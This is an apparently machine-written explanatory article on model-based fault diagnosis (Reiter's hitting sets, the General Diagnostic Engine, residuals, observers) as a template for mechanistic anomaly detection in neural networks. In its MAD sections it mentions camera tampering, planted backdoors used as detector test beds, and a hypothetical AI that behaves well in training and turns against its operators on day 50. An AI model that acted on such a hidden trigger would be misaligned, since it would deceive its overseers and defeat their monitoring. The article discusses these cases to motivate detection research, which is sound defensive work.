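# Model-based diagnosis as a template for detecting anomalous mechanisms in neural networks

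## Finding faults in machines and unusual mechanisms in neural networks

Model-based diagnosis is a family of methods for finding faults in a machine by comparing what it does with a description of how it behaves when nothing is wrong. Engineers apply it to aircraft, chemical plants, industrial robots and car engines. Diagnosis can take up more than half of the software in an engine's control computer (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020, *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*). Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), a much younger research problem in AI safety, is the task of flagging when a neural network produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual internal reason. Researchers in both fields start from an account of how the system normally works, treat departures from it as suspicious, and would like to avoid having to list everything that could go wrong. Model-based diagnosis has had about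 fifty years to develop definitions, algorithms and guarantees, some of which may carry over to MAD.

### A circuit with a wrong voltage

*Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) illustrates model-based diagnosis with a very simple circuit. Two resistors in series, R1 and R2, connect a point at 10 volts to a point at 0 volts. Each should have a resistance of 1 ohm, so the voltage at the junction between them, $10 \times R_2/(R_1+R_2)$, should be 5 volts. The measured voltage is 1 volt.

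The formula, the wiring and the two nominal resistances make up the system model, which describes how the circuit behaves when nothing is wrong. R1 and R2 are its components, the parts that the model lets be normal or abnormal independently of each other. The disagreement between the predicted 5 volts and the measured 1 volt is a discrepancy. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet (2019), in *BRIDGE*, divide fault-finding into three tasks. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and the reading of 1 volt is enough for that. Isolation means finding where. The prediction of 5 volts relied on both resistors, so they form a conflict, a set of components that cannot all be normal. But the reading fits a fault in R1 alone just as well as a fault in R2 alone. Each of these possibilities is a diagnosis, a set of components that can be abnormal, with all the others normal, without contradicting the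 observations.

The third task, identification, is to find what kind of fault it is. A reading of 1 volt requires $R_1 = 9R_2$. If only one resistor is at fault, either R1 has risen to 9 ohms or R2 has dropped to a ninth of an ohm. Measuring the current would show which, since it would be 1 ampere in the first case and 9 in the second, compared with 5 in a healthy circuit.

In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) count among the method's main attractions that it needs correct models of the parts but no models of their faults, so nobody has to specify beforehand how a resistor fails. However, the troubleshooter must assume that the system model is right and attribute every discrepancy to the machine. A scientist testing a theory would take the same kind of discrepancy as a reason to change the model.

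A fault can also leave the reading unchanged. If both resistors drift to 2 ohms, the junction still sits at 5 volts. Nyberg and Frisk give the example of a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp, in which the switch can stick open or closed and the lamp can break. If the switch is told to close and the lamp lights, either nothing is wrong or the switch is stuck closed. In the second case the lamp is lit for the wrong reason, but it looks the same in both. The fault shows only when the switch is told to open and the lamp stays on. Nyberg and Frisk call a fault that triggers no alarm a missed alarm, and an alarm without a fault a false alarm.

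### Two traditions

Two research communities developed these ideas, and well into the 2000s each found the other's concepts obscure. Control engineers were first, and Nyberg and Frisk date the earliest research reports to the start of the 1970s, with chemical plants and aerospace among the first applications. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971), an MIT doctoral thesis, describes filters whose error signals indicate which sensor or actuator has failed. By the middle of the decade there was enough work for a survey, *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975). The engineers' central tool is the residual, a quantity that stays near zero while the system is normal. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes one way to compute a residual, which is to predict the output on the assumption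 that nothing has changed and subtract the prediction from the actual output.

The second tradition grew out of artificial intelligence. Hamscher and Davis list circuit-troubleshooting programs going back to 1976. The general theory followed in 1987, in a paper by de Kleer and Williams and another by Reiter, *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, both in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Reiter writes the system model as logical sentences of the form "if this component is not abnormal, then its output is X". A diagnostic problem exists when those sentences, the observations and the assumption that every component is normal contradict one another. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still defines this approach as one that models only correct behaviour.

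The control and logical traditions differ most in how they treat components. As Travé-Massuyès and Escobet explain, control engineers usually describe a system as a whole, using equations, and components are not central to their work. The logical tradition describes each component separately and attaches to each description an assumption that the component is working normally. According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), the control side has concentrated on designing residuals that reveal a fault, and the AI side on isolating it.

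### Layers and activations

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers with a great many adjustable constants, its weights. It computes in stages, called layers. The first layer takes the input (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say), forms many weighted sums of it, and puts each sum through a simple rule such as "replace negative values by zero". The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer gives the output. In symbols, a basic layer computes

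$$h_{k+1} = \varphi(W_k h_k + b_k),$$

where $W_k$ and $b_k$ hold the weights and $\varphi$ is the simple rule. The numbers in $h_k$ are the activations of layer $k$ for that input. Training sets the weights, and after training they stay put. The activations change with every input.

A neural network can produce the same output through different internal activations. For example, a small network might take two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as input, have two internal units with activations $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and output $h_1 + h_2$. The inputs $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ both give 3. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell them apart, but the activations $(h_1, h_2)$ are $(3, 0)$ for the first input and $(0, 3)$ for the second.

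### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the problem of mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, short for "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of extracting what a model has inferred about the world when its ordinary outputs do not show it.

In this example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system that is very good at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour predicts that they will keep showing the diamond. It may predict this because the diamond will stay where it is, or because it predicts that a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted pictures are the same in each case, so checking them can't show whether the diamond will still be there.

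But the system may arrive at the pictures in different ways. Suppose the diamond normally looks stable because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that does not change. The image is also stable when a robber has swapped in a fake, but only because the robber looked at the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. If the system predicts camera images by modelling such events, its internal computation should differ between the two cases. One could then ask, for each new prediction, whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, without first listing the tricks robbers might use.

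Stated generally, the problem has three ingredients. The first is a real-valued function $f$, which combines a model with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Next comes a training set $D$, on which $f(x)$ varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Finally there is a new input $x^*$. The question is how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

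comes from the reasons that explain the variation on $D$, and how much comes from new ones. For this to be useful, $D$ has to consist of trusted data, meaning examples on which one is willing to assume that the model behaves for normal reasons. In the vault, those would be recordings without tampering.

In the two-unit network, let $D$ contain $(1,-1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(3,-1)$. The outputs are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2, and all the variation comes through $h_1$ because $h_2$ is zero throughout. The output for $(3,-1)$ is 1 above the mean, and $h_1$ accounts for all of the difference. The output for $(-1,3)$ is also 1 above the mean, but $h_1$ falls from its mean of 2 to zero, contributing $-2$, and $h_2$ rises from zero to 3, contributing $+3$. The usual mechanism, $h_1$, would have produced an output of 0 on its own.

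Large networks do not split into sums like this, and for them the definition's weakness is that it depends on what counts as a "reason". ARC wanted an explanation of how the model's weights and the inputs produce a regularity in the outputs, but said in 2022 that it did not yet have an adequate notion of such an explanation.

A language model might write a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong, either because the model lacks the correct information or because it has the information but predicts that the character would not. ARC proposed pairs of mechanisms like these as practice problems, in which a detector is given many examples produced by one mechanism and must pick out the first one produced by the other. For a cleaner test, it recommended backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.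 Whoever planted the trigger knows exactly which inputs activate the second mechanism, so scoring a detector is easy.

### Why this is not outlier detection

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things with unusual measurements. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of a widget factory. Nobody can say exactly what a bad widget is, but most widgets are good, so the factory measures them all and throws out any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements.

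MAD applies the idea to how a model handles an input, and either the input or the mechanism can be unusual without the other being so. If a model that has learned to add is given larger numbers than it has ever received, the input is an outlier, but Xu would not want an alarm as long as the model adds them by the same procedure as before. In the two-unit network, $(50,-1)$ is such a case, since it lies far outside $D$ but all of its deviation comes through $h_1$, as usual.

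The same interview also covered the opposite case, a hypothetical AI system that checks every day whether it is day 50 yet, behaves well if it is not, and acts against its operators if it is. Its training covered days 1 to 40. As an input, "day 50" is barely more unusual than "day 41", so a detector that looked only at dates would have little reason to treat them differently. But inside the system, the check gives a different result on day 50 than it gave throughout training. Any explanation of the good behaviour in training must include the fact that the check always came out negative, and that explanation no longer holds on day 50.

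Looking for outliers among the activations instead of the inputs comes closer to detecting unusual mechanisms, but it can still flag a normal one. The input $(50,-1)$ produces $h_1 = 50$, which is far beyond anything on $D$, even though the mechanism has not changed.

### What would have to correspond

The stuck switch and the tampered camera are alike because in both, a normal visible result has an abnormal cause. ARC's essay does not mention model-based diagnosis, however, and the two problems differ. A fault in a circuit is a change in the circuit, such as a 1 ohm resistor becoming a 9 ohm one. A network has the same weights when it processes $x^*$ as when it processed $D$, so an anomaly comes from using a different part of an unchanged network. An unusual mechanism is also not always bad. Nyberg and Frisk define a fault as an "unpermitted" deviation, which implies that somebody has decided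 what is permitted, whereas $D$ contains only examples of what has been usual. Filan pointed out to Xu that an AI system that invents a new medicine may well be reasoning in a way it never did in training.

The available information also differs. A troubleshooter has a circuit diagram but can probe only a few points. Anyone with a neural network's weights can read every activation exactly, but there is no diagram, because training produced the weights and no engineer designed the mechanism. Even for ordinary machines, Pill and de Kleer (2024), in *Challenges for Model-Based Diagnosis*, list obtaining the model as one of the field's open challenges. But they let any part of a system description count as a component, as long as it can have its own assumption of normality.

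| | In a machine | Possible counterpart in a neural network | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System model | Equations or logical rules for normal behaviour, usually from the design | An explanation of the network's behaviour on trusted data | Whether anyone can find one that is precise enough to contradict |
| Components | Resistors, switches, sensors | Units, layers, or steps in an explanation | Whether these can be normal or abnormal independently of each other |
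| Observations | A few measurements | The input, the output and every activation | Which of the many numbers bear on the question |
| Faults | A part that no longer does what it should | A new mechanism behind an ordinary output | Whether "new" is a good enough stand-in for "harmful" |

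## Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

With only two resistors, we can find the conflict and both diagnoses by inspection. Diagnosing a machine with hundreds of parts requires definitions that a computer can apply, which Reiter supplied in 1987. The system description, SD, is the system model written as logical sentences. COMPS is a finite list of the system's components. OBS is the set of observations, also written as logical sentences.

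The predicate AB, short for "abnormal", connects the three. For an adder $c$, the rule for normal behaviour is

$$\text{ADDER}(c) \wedge \neg\text{AB}(c) \Rightarrow \text{out}(c) = \text{in}_1(c) + \text{in}_2(c).$$

SD contains nothing about abnormal adders, so the output of one could be any number at all. A surprising reading therefore contradicts only the assumption that every component is normal, and withdrawing enough of that assumption removes the contradiction. A diagnosis is a set $\Delta$ of components for which this works, so that

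$$\text{SD} \cup \text{OBS} \cup \{\text{AB}(c) : c \in \Delta\} \cup \{\neg\text{AB}(c) : c \in \text{COMPS} \setminus \Delta\}$$

is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it.

Declaring every component abnormal usually passes this test, but it doesn't help a repairer. Reiter therefore kept the word "diagnosis" for minimal sets, which contain no smaller diagnosis. De Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter (1992), in *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems*, extended the term to every set that passes. They also worked out when the minimal diagnoses determine all the others. This holds if SD describes only normal behaviour, because adding components to a diagnosis then always gives another diagnosis.

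### Three multipliers and two adders

The field's standard example is a small arithmetic circuit, which Reiter credits to Davis. The numbers below come from Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, who use the circuit to compare logical diagnosis with the control engineers' residuals. Three multipliers feed two adders:

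$$M_1: x = ac, \quad M_2: y = bd, \quad M_3: z = ce, \quad A_1: f = x + y, \quad A_2: g = y + z.$$

The inputs are $a=2$, $b=2$, $c=3$, $d=3$ and $e=2$. Each multiplier should output 6, so $f$ and $g$ should both be 12, but the readings are $f=10$ and $g=12$. Nobody has yet measured the internal values $x$, $y$ and $z$.

The prediction $f=12$ relied on M1, M2 and A1, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict. A less obvious conflict depends on the reading of $g$, even though that reading is correct. Suppose M3 and A2 are normal. Then $z=6$, and $y$ must be $12-6=6$, whether or not M2 is normal. If M1 and A1 are also normal, $x=6$ and $f=12$, which again contradicts the reading of 10. So {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict too. Any larger set that contains one of these is also a conflict but adds no information.

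Reiter's central theorem states that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set is a set of components that shares at least one member with each conflict. A proposed diagnosis that misses a conflict implies that every member of that conflict is normal, which is impossible. If the diagnosis hits every conflict, the remaining components contain no conflict, so they can all be normal without contradiction.

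In the circuit, A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}, so {A1} and {M1} are minimal diagnoses. A diagnosis that contains neither A1 nor M1 must include M2 to hit the first conflict and either A2 or M3 to hit the second, so the other minimal diagnoses are {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Of the 32 subsets of the five components, 27 are diagnoses, and each contains at least one of these four.

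If M1 alone is broken, it outputs 4. If A1 alone is broken, it adds 6 and 6 and gets 10. In both double faults, M2 outputs 4, which accounts for $f$, and a second error happens to restore the expected value at $g$, either because M3 outputs 8 or because A2 adds 4 and 6 and gets 12. The definition allows any such coincidence, however implausible, unless we add models of how parts actually fail.

### Searching without a full list of conflicts

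Reiter's algorithm computes conflicts only as it needs them, rather than computing them all before finding the hitting sets. It grows a tree in which each node represents a set of suspected components. At each node, a theorem prover checks whether all the other components can be normal. If they can, the suspected components form a diagnosis. Otherwise, the prover returns a conflict among the other components, and the tree branches once for each member of that conflict.

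At the root, no component is suspected, and the prover might return the conflict {A1, M1, M2}. Suspecting either A1 or M1 alone restores consistency, so those two branches end in diagnoses. Suspecting M2 alone does not, and the prover returns {A1, A2, M1, M3}. Adding A2 or M3 to M2 gives the two double faults. Adding A1 or M1 would only enlarge a diagnosis already found, so the algorithm drops those branches without calling the prover. The search takes six prover calls. Because the tree grows level by level, the search finds single faults before double faults, and an engineer who thinks triple faults are too unlikely to matter can stop after the double faults.

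Greiner and colleagues (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, showed that Reiter's published algorithm can miss diagnoses. They gave a revised algorithm and proved it correct.

### The General Diagnostic Engine

De Kleer and Williams independently developed the same account of minimal diagnoses and built it into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE). They ran it on the same circuit with slightly different inputs, which also make every product 6, so their results apply here too.

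GDE stores each predicted value together with the smallest sets of components whose normality is enough to derive it. It also reasons backwards through components. Signals in an adder flow only from inputs to output, but if the output is 10 and one input is 6, a normal adder's other input must be 4. After the readings $f=10$ and $g=12$, GDE holds these entries for the three internal wires:

| Wire | Value | Components whose normality is enough to derive it |
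|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 6 | {M1} |
| $x$ | 4 | {A1, M2} or {A1, A2, M3} |
| $y$ | 6 | {M2} or {A2, M3} |
| $y$ | 4 | {A1, M1} |
| $z$ | 6 | {M3} or {A2, M2} |
| $z$ | 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

The rows for $x$ show both conflicts. The wire cannot carry both 6 and 4, so combining {M1} with either {A1, M2} or {A1, A2, M3} gives a conflict. GDE records every inference step, so when a new measurement arrives, it computes only the new consequences.

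If two routes lead to the same value, however, GDE infers nothing about the components involved, because a broken component can still give the right value, as the stuck switch did.

The program then ranks the candidates, which are the possible sets of broken components. It needs only a failure probability for each component and assumes that components fail independently. De Kleer and Williams set the probability at 0.01, which makes any particular single fault 99 times as likely as any particular double fault. Before anyone measures the outputs, the probability that nothing is broken is 0.951. The reading $f=10$ rules that out and leaves A1, M1 and M2 as the most likely single faults, at 0.323 each. The reading $g=12$ then eliminates M2 as a single fault, because an error in M2 alone would have changed both outputs.

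The 27 surviving diagnoses comprise two single faults, nine double faults and 16 larger sets that add very little to the total probability. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of about $1/(2 + 9/99) \approx 0.478$, while {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} have about 0.005 each. This calculation ignores that some candidates predict no particular value for an output, which makes the actual reading less likely under those candidates. De Kleer and Williams report that ignoring this rarely affects how many measurements are needed.

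### Which wire to measure next

At this point A1 and M1 are equally suspect and only another measurement can separate them. GDE chooses one by calculating how much uncertainty would remain afterwards. Its gauge of uncertainty is the entropy of the candidates,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that candidate $i$ is the true one. Entropy is highest when all the candidates are equally likely and approaches zero as one of them becomes nearly certain. It is also a rough guide to how many more measurements the troubleshooter will have to make.

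A measurement can have several outcomes, so GDE averages the remaining entropy over them. If every candidate predicts a definite value for the wire in question, the average simplifies to

$$H_{\text{after}} = H + \sum_k q_k \log q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$. The sum is negative, and its size is the entropy of the outcome itself. The best wire to measure is therefore the one whose value is hardest to predict. Candidates that make no prediction add a correction term, but GDE can still compute the answer from the current probabilities without simulating what would follow each outcome.

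The best measurement to make first is $x$, the output of M1. Its two likely values are about equally probable: 6 if A1 alone is broken and 4 if M1 alone is. For $y$ and $z$, both leading candidates predict 6, so measuring either would probably just confirm that value. On GDE's scale, where lower is better and 1 means that a measurement is useless, $x$ scores 0.28, $y$ 0.94 and $z$ 0.97.

If $x$ is 4, M1 must be broken, because a normal M1 would have produced 6. If $x$ is 6, the minimal diagnoses are {A1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Any other value means that M1 and at least one other component are broken.

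The same rule reproduces what an experienced troubleshooter would do with a chain of four inverters. If only the input to the chain is known, GDE recommends measuring the final output, where an error from any of the four could appear. If that output is wrong, GDE recommends measuring the midpoint. But if the first inverter has a failure probability of 0.025 and the others 0.01, it recommends measuring just after the first instead.

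A diagnosis can have a high probability and still be wrong, as de Kleer and Williams's worked example shows. In their example, M2 outputs 4 instead of 6 and A2's output is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at $g$. GDE measures $x$, finds 6, and gives {A1} a probability of 0.942. They suggest 0.9 as a possible threshold for stopping, and a higher one where a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A repairer who stopped at 0.9 would replace A1, which is working correctly. Measuring $y$ next gives 4, which proves that M2 is broken and that at least one other component is too. Measuring $z$ then gives 6, which raises the probability of {A2, M2} to 0.970.

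A measurement can produce new minimal diagnoses as well as rule out existing ones. Reiter considers what happens if $y$ turns out to be 5. The diagnoses {A1} and {M1} both require $y$ to be 6, while {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} both require it to be 4, so all four fail. Four triple faults replace them, each made up of M2, one of A1 and M1, and one of A2 and M3. Reiter proves that any new minimal diagnosis that appears in this way contains all the components of a rejected one, plus at least one more. Divide and conquer, which uses measurements only to narrow the existing list of diagnoses, is therefore safe only for someone who is sure that there is a single fault.

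Diagnosing from few measurements matters because probing a circuit is laborious. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ were all known, the troubleshooter could check each component against its own inputs and output, and every minimal conflict would have a single member. None of these papers discusses neural networks, but a network's activations can all be read, so its components could be checked in the same way. Hitting sets would be useful there only if the components could not be checked one at a time, as might be the case with the steps of an explanation.

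### What it costs

The number of candidate diagnoses doubles with each added component, so a system with 20 components has more than a million. *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* (Stern, Kalech and colleagues) considers a system of 1,000 components whose smallest diagnosis has five members. A search that tries smaller sets first must rule out about 41 billion sets of four before it finds that diagnosis.

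Working from conflicts avoids much of this search, but it requires computing the minimal conflicts and then their minimal hitting sets. Stern and colleagues note that both problems are NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow very rapidly with the size of the system. Finding the hitting set with the fewest members is also hard, but for models of normal behaviour, finding a single hitting set with no redundant members takes time proportional to the number of components multiplied by the number of conflicts.

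Many programs save time by collecting only some of the conflicts, but then a hitting set may not be a diagnosis, so they have to check each one for consistency. In the circuit, {M2} hits the conflict {A1, M1, M2} but is not a diagnosis, because it misses the other conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}. Stern and colleagues point out that when a set fails the check, the components outside it form a conflict, which the program can use to guide the rest of the search. They also prove that, conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses. For the circuit, a set that hits {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} must contain A1 and M1, plus either M2 or both A2 and M3, which gives the two original conflicts. In their experiments, an algorithm that alternates between searching for conflicts and searching for diagnoses found a smallest diagnosis faster than a leading earlier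 method.

In practice, GDE usually does better than its worst case. De Kleer and Williams observe that one, two or three broken parts usually explain the symptoms, so its work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults. For very large devices, they propose grouping components into modules and looking inside a module only when there is evidence against it. GDE's efficiency also depends on sparse connections. Engineers usually design circuits so that each part interacts with only a few others, but in a fully connected layer of a neural network, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer.

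No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary set of first-order sentences is consistent, so no program can diagnose every system that Reiter's definitions cover. Consistency is decidable, however, for Boolean circuits and linear equations.

### What the method takes for granted

The list of components must be complete before diagnosis starts. Reiter acknowledges that this excludes bridge faults, in which two wires touch and create a connection that is not in the design. The model of each component must also be correct, and the faults must lie in the components, not in how they are connected.

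An incorrect model can lead GDE to blame a healthy part. Suppose all five parts of the circuit are healthy, but someone has wired M1 to $b$ instead of $c$. M1 then correctly multiplies 2 by 2, so $x=4$, $f=10$ and $g=12$, which match the readings above. GDE would recommend measuring $x$ and, given the result of 4, conclude with certainty that M1 is broken. Replacing M1 would change nothing. GDE's reasoning is valid given the model, but it relies on the false assumption that the wiring matches the diagram.

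GDE also assumes that taking a measurement does not disturb the device and that components do not change their behaviour over time, which excludes intermittent faults. Researchers still study these problems. *Investigating the Problem of Misdiagnosis in Model-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Kościelny and Bartyś, 2025) analyses the diagnoses that four methods generate and discusses cases where a logically correct diagnosis contradicts the physical state of the system.

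Some of these restrictions depend on how one writes the model. De Kleer and Williams let a component be a process or even a step in a logical inference, and they treat "there are no short circuits" as an assumption that one can withdraw in a diagnosis. A modeller who thinks of miswiring can therefore include the wires as components, but the method still cannot trace a fault to anything the modeller left out.

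### Diagnoses as causes

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) makes precise the idea that broken parts are causes. It starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, which identifies causes by changing the values of variables. A value is a counterfactual cause of an outcome if changing it alone changes the outcome. It is an actual cause if changing it changes the outcome once certain other values have also been changed, provided that those other changes would not change the outcome by themselves. Its responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed.

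Bertossi applies this to diagnosis by treating the contradiction between the model and the observations as the outcome, and the assumptions that each component is normal as the variables. A component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis on its own, and an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. In the arithmetic circuit, A1 and M1 have a responsibility of 1. M2, A2 and M3 belong only to minimal diagnoses of two components, so theirs is 1/2. Responsibility ranks components without failure rates, but more coarsely than GDE, which calculates that {A1} is about 99 times as likely as {A2, M2}.

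Bertossi also uses the connection in the other direction, to explain the output of a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs. In one example, the classifier is a small logic circuit with four binary inputs that labels the input $(1,0,1,0)$ as 0. Bertossi supposes that the label should have been 1, treats each input value as a component that might be abnormal, and looks for diagnoses. Flipping the second value changes the label to 1, so that value is a diagnosis and hence a counterfactual cause of the label 0.

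The procedure needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a neural network whose internals are hidden. Computing responsibility is intractable in general, though, even for binary inputs. The procedure also assumes that the classifier's internal gates are working normally and explains the output entirely by the input, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection needs the abnormality assumptions to apply to the computation between input and output.

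## Residuals and redundancy relations

Control engineers do most of their diagnostic reasoning before any readings come in, whereas the General Diagnostic Engine does all of its reasoning afterward. They use the system model to derive equations that contain only sensor readings and the commands sent to the machine, so checking the machine while it runs takes little more than arithmetic. Each equation is called an analytical redundancy relation, and it must hold as long as certain components are normal. Moving all its terms to one side gives a residual, which is zero when the relation holds.

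Travé-Massuyès and Escobet illustrate the derivation with water tanks. A pump fills a tank at a rate proportional to its setting $u$, and water drains out at a rate proportional to the square root of the level $x$:

$$\dot{x} = a_1 u - a_2\sqrt{x}.$$

The dot means "rate of change", and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are known constants. Nobody observes $x$ directly, but a sensor reports $y=\sqrt{x}$. To eliminate $x$, we substitute $y^2$ for it. The rate of change of $y^2$ is $2y\dot{y}$, so in a healthy tank

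$$r = 2y\dot{y} + a_2 y - a_1 u = 0.$$

Suppose both constants are 1 and the pump runs at 3, so the sensor settles at 3. Then the tank starts leaking at a steady rate of 0.5. The sensor reading falls to 2.5 and stays there. That reading is normal on its own, because a sound tank would give it with the pump at 2.5. But the residual is $2.5 - 3 = -0.5$. It has been $-0.5$ since the leak began, because the first term made up the difference while the level was falling.

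Chow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), divides fault detection into two stages, generating residuals and deciding what they mean. The second stage is necessary because real sensors are noisy, so a residual is never exactly zero and someone has to choose how large a value counts as a violation.

### The linear case

When the readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities, matrix algebra does the elimination. Write

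$$y = Hx + Df + v.$$

Here $y$ lists the readings, $x$ the unknown quantities and $f$ the sizes of any faults (in the arithmetic circuit, $f$ was an output wire). The matrix $H$ gives the effect of the unknown quantities on each reading, $D$ gives the effect of the faults, and $v$ is noise. The next step is to find a matrix $W$ for which $WH=0$ and multiply both sides by it:

$$r = Wy = WDf + Wv.$$

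The unknown quantities have dropped out, whatever their values were. Only faults and noise remain.

If three thermometers measure the temperature of the same room, the single unknown is that temperature, and $H$ is a column of three ones. One suitable $W$ has the rows $(1,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$, which compare the first thermometer with the second and the second with the third. If the readings are 20, 20 and 23 degrees, then $r=(0,-3)$. A fault in the first thermometer would push $r$ along the direction $(1,0)$, a fault in the second along $(-1,1)$, and a fault in the third along $(0,-1)$. Here $r$ is 3 times the last of these, so the third thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. With only two thermometers, the single residual would be their difference, which would show that one of them was wrong, but not which. If all the thermometers drifted by the same amount, no choice of $W$ would reveal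 it.

Chow calls this direct redundancy, because the readings are related at each instant. Temporal redundancy relates readings at different times. A position sensor on an object moving at constant speed, for example, should satisfy

$$y(k) - 2y(k-1) + y(k-2) = 0,$$

where $k$ counts time steps. The sensor can therefore be checked against its own past, with no second sensor. Chow shows that in a linear system every sensor has some relation of this kind, involving its own past readings and the commands, provided the window of readings is long enough.

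The same algebra covers both cases. If the state changes according to $x(k+1)=Ax(k)$ and the readings are $Cx(k)$, then $p+1$ successive sets of readings depend on the starting state through the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^p$. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) stacks these into one tall matrix, which serves as $H$. If the machine also receives commands, their known effect must be subtracted from the readings first.

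All of this assumes that $H$ is right. If a thermometer's scale is slightly off, the difference between two healthy thermometers will vary with the temperature. One remedy is to choose relations that depend on the best-known parts of the model. In Chow's example from work on aircraft sensors, an aircraft's acceleration is exactly the rate of change of its velocity. Its acceleration also depends on its velocity through aerodynamic forces, but engineers estimate that dependence from measurements, and the estimate can be rather inaccurate. A residual based on the first relation is much less sensitive to errors in the model.

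Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* treats the choice of redundancy relation as an optimisation problem, in which the best relation has the smallest worst-case residual when the machine is healthy. Chow, Lou and colleagues found an easier calculation. They list a finite number of plausible models and use a standard matrix decomposition to find the relations that come closest to holding in all of them, ranked from most to least robust. They note that the most robust relation may not be the most useful, because a less robust one may react far more strongly to the fault an engineer is worried about.

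### Running a corrected copy

Another way to compute a residual is to simulate the machine while it runs and use the measurements to keep the simulation on track. Engineers call such a corrected copy an observer. For a machine with

$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), \qquad y(k) = Cx(k),$$

where $u$ is the list of commands, the observer is

$$\hat{x}(k+1) = A\hat{x}(k) + Bu(k) + K\,r(k), \qquad r(k) = y(k) - C\hat{x}(k).$$

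The residual is the output error, the difference between the machine's readings and the copy's. The gain matrix $K$ sets how strongly each error corrects the copy.

At first the copy will usually be in the wrong state, because nobody knows the true one. Subtracting the copy's equation from the machine's shows what happens to the error $e = x-\hat{x}$:

$$e(k+1) = (A-KC)\,e(k).$$

With a suitable gain, the error shrinks towards zero, and so does the residual. If an actuator then fails, the machine stops following its commands while the copy continues to follow them. This adds a term $b\,n(k)$ to the right-hand side, and the residual moves away from zero again. Here $b$ is the column of $B$ for that actuator, and $n(k)$ is the size of the malfunction at step $k$.

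Beard had worked out a continuous-time version of this in 1971, under the name "detection filter". He aimed to choose the gain so that different failures push the error in different directions. If the sensors reveal the whole state, the error from a failed actuator settles along the direction $b$, however the malfunction varies over time. The error's direction then identifies the actuator, and its length carries information about the malfunction. A failed sensor is harder to identify, because the error it causes generally moves within a plane. When the sensors reveal only part of the state, getting the same information may take several filters.

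Beard explains that an estimator of the machine's state should suppress all errors as far as possible, whereas a detection filter has to make certain errors stand out, which a filter designed as an estimator would do only by coincidence. Jones (1973) took up failure detection in linear systems in another MIT thesis, and Chow treats the detection filters of Beard and Jones together. By 1975, when Willsky wrote *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems*, the alternatives included statistical tests on the output errors of filters.

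The gain also determines how long a fault stays visible. Chow considers a vehicle with a velocity sensor and an accelerometer. The copy's prediction of each new velocity is its last prediction, plus the measured acceleration times the time step, plus a fraction $h$ of the last residual. The table gives the noise-free residuals for a one-second time step, starting when each fault first has an effect.

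| Gain $h$ | Velocity sensor reads 2 m/s too high | Accelerometer reads 0.1 m/s² too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, then 0 from the next step on | −0.1 at every step |
| 0.2 | 2, 1.6, 1.28, fading to 0 | −0.1, −0.18, −0.24, settling at −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 at every step | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, growing without limit |

With $h=1$, the residual compares each reading with the previous one plus the change measured by the accelerometer. A faulty velocity sensor then shows up for only one step, because after that both readings contain the same error and it cancels. If the monitor misses that step, this residual will not reveal the fault later. With $h=0$, the copy runs uncorrected and the fault stays visible, but the accelerometer's noise accumulates in the prediction. Gains in between limit the noise, but the copy gradually takes on the velocity sensor's error, so the fault fades from the residual.

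### The circuit's three relations

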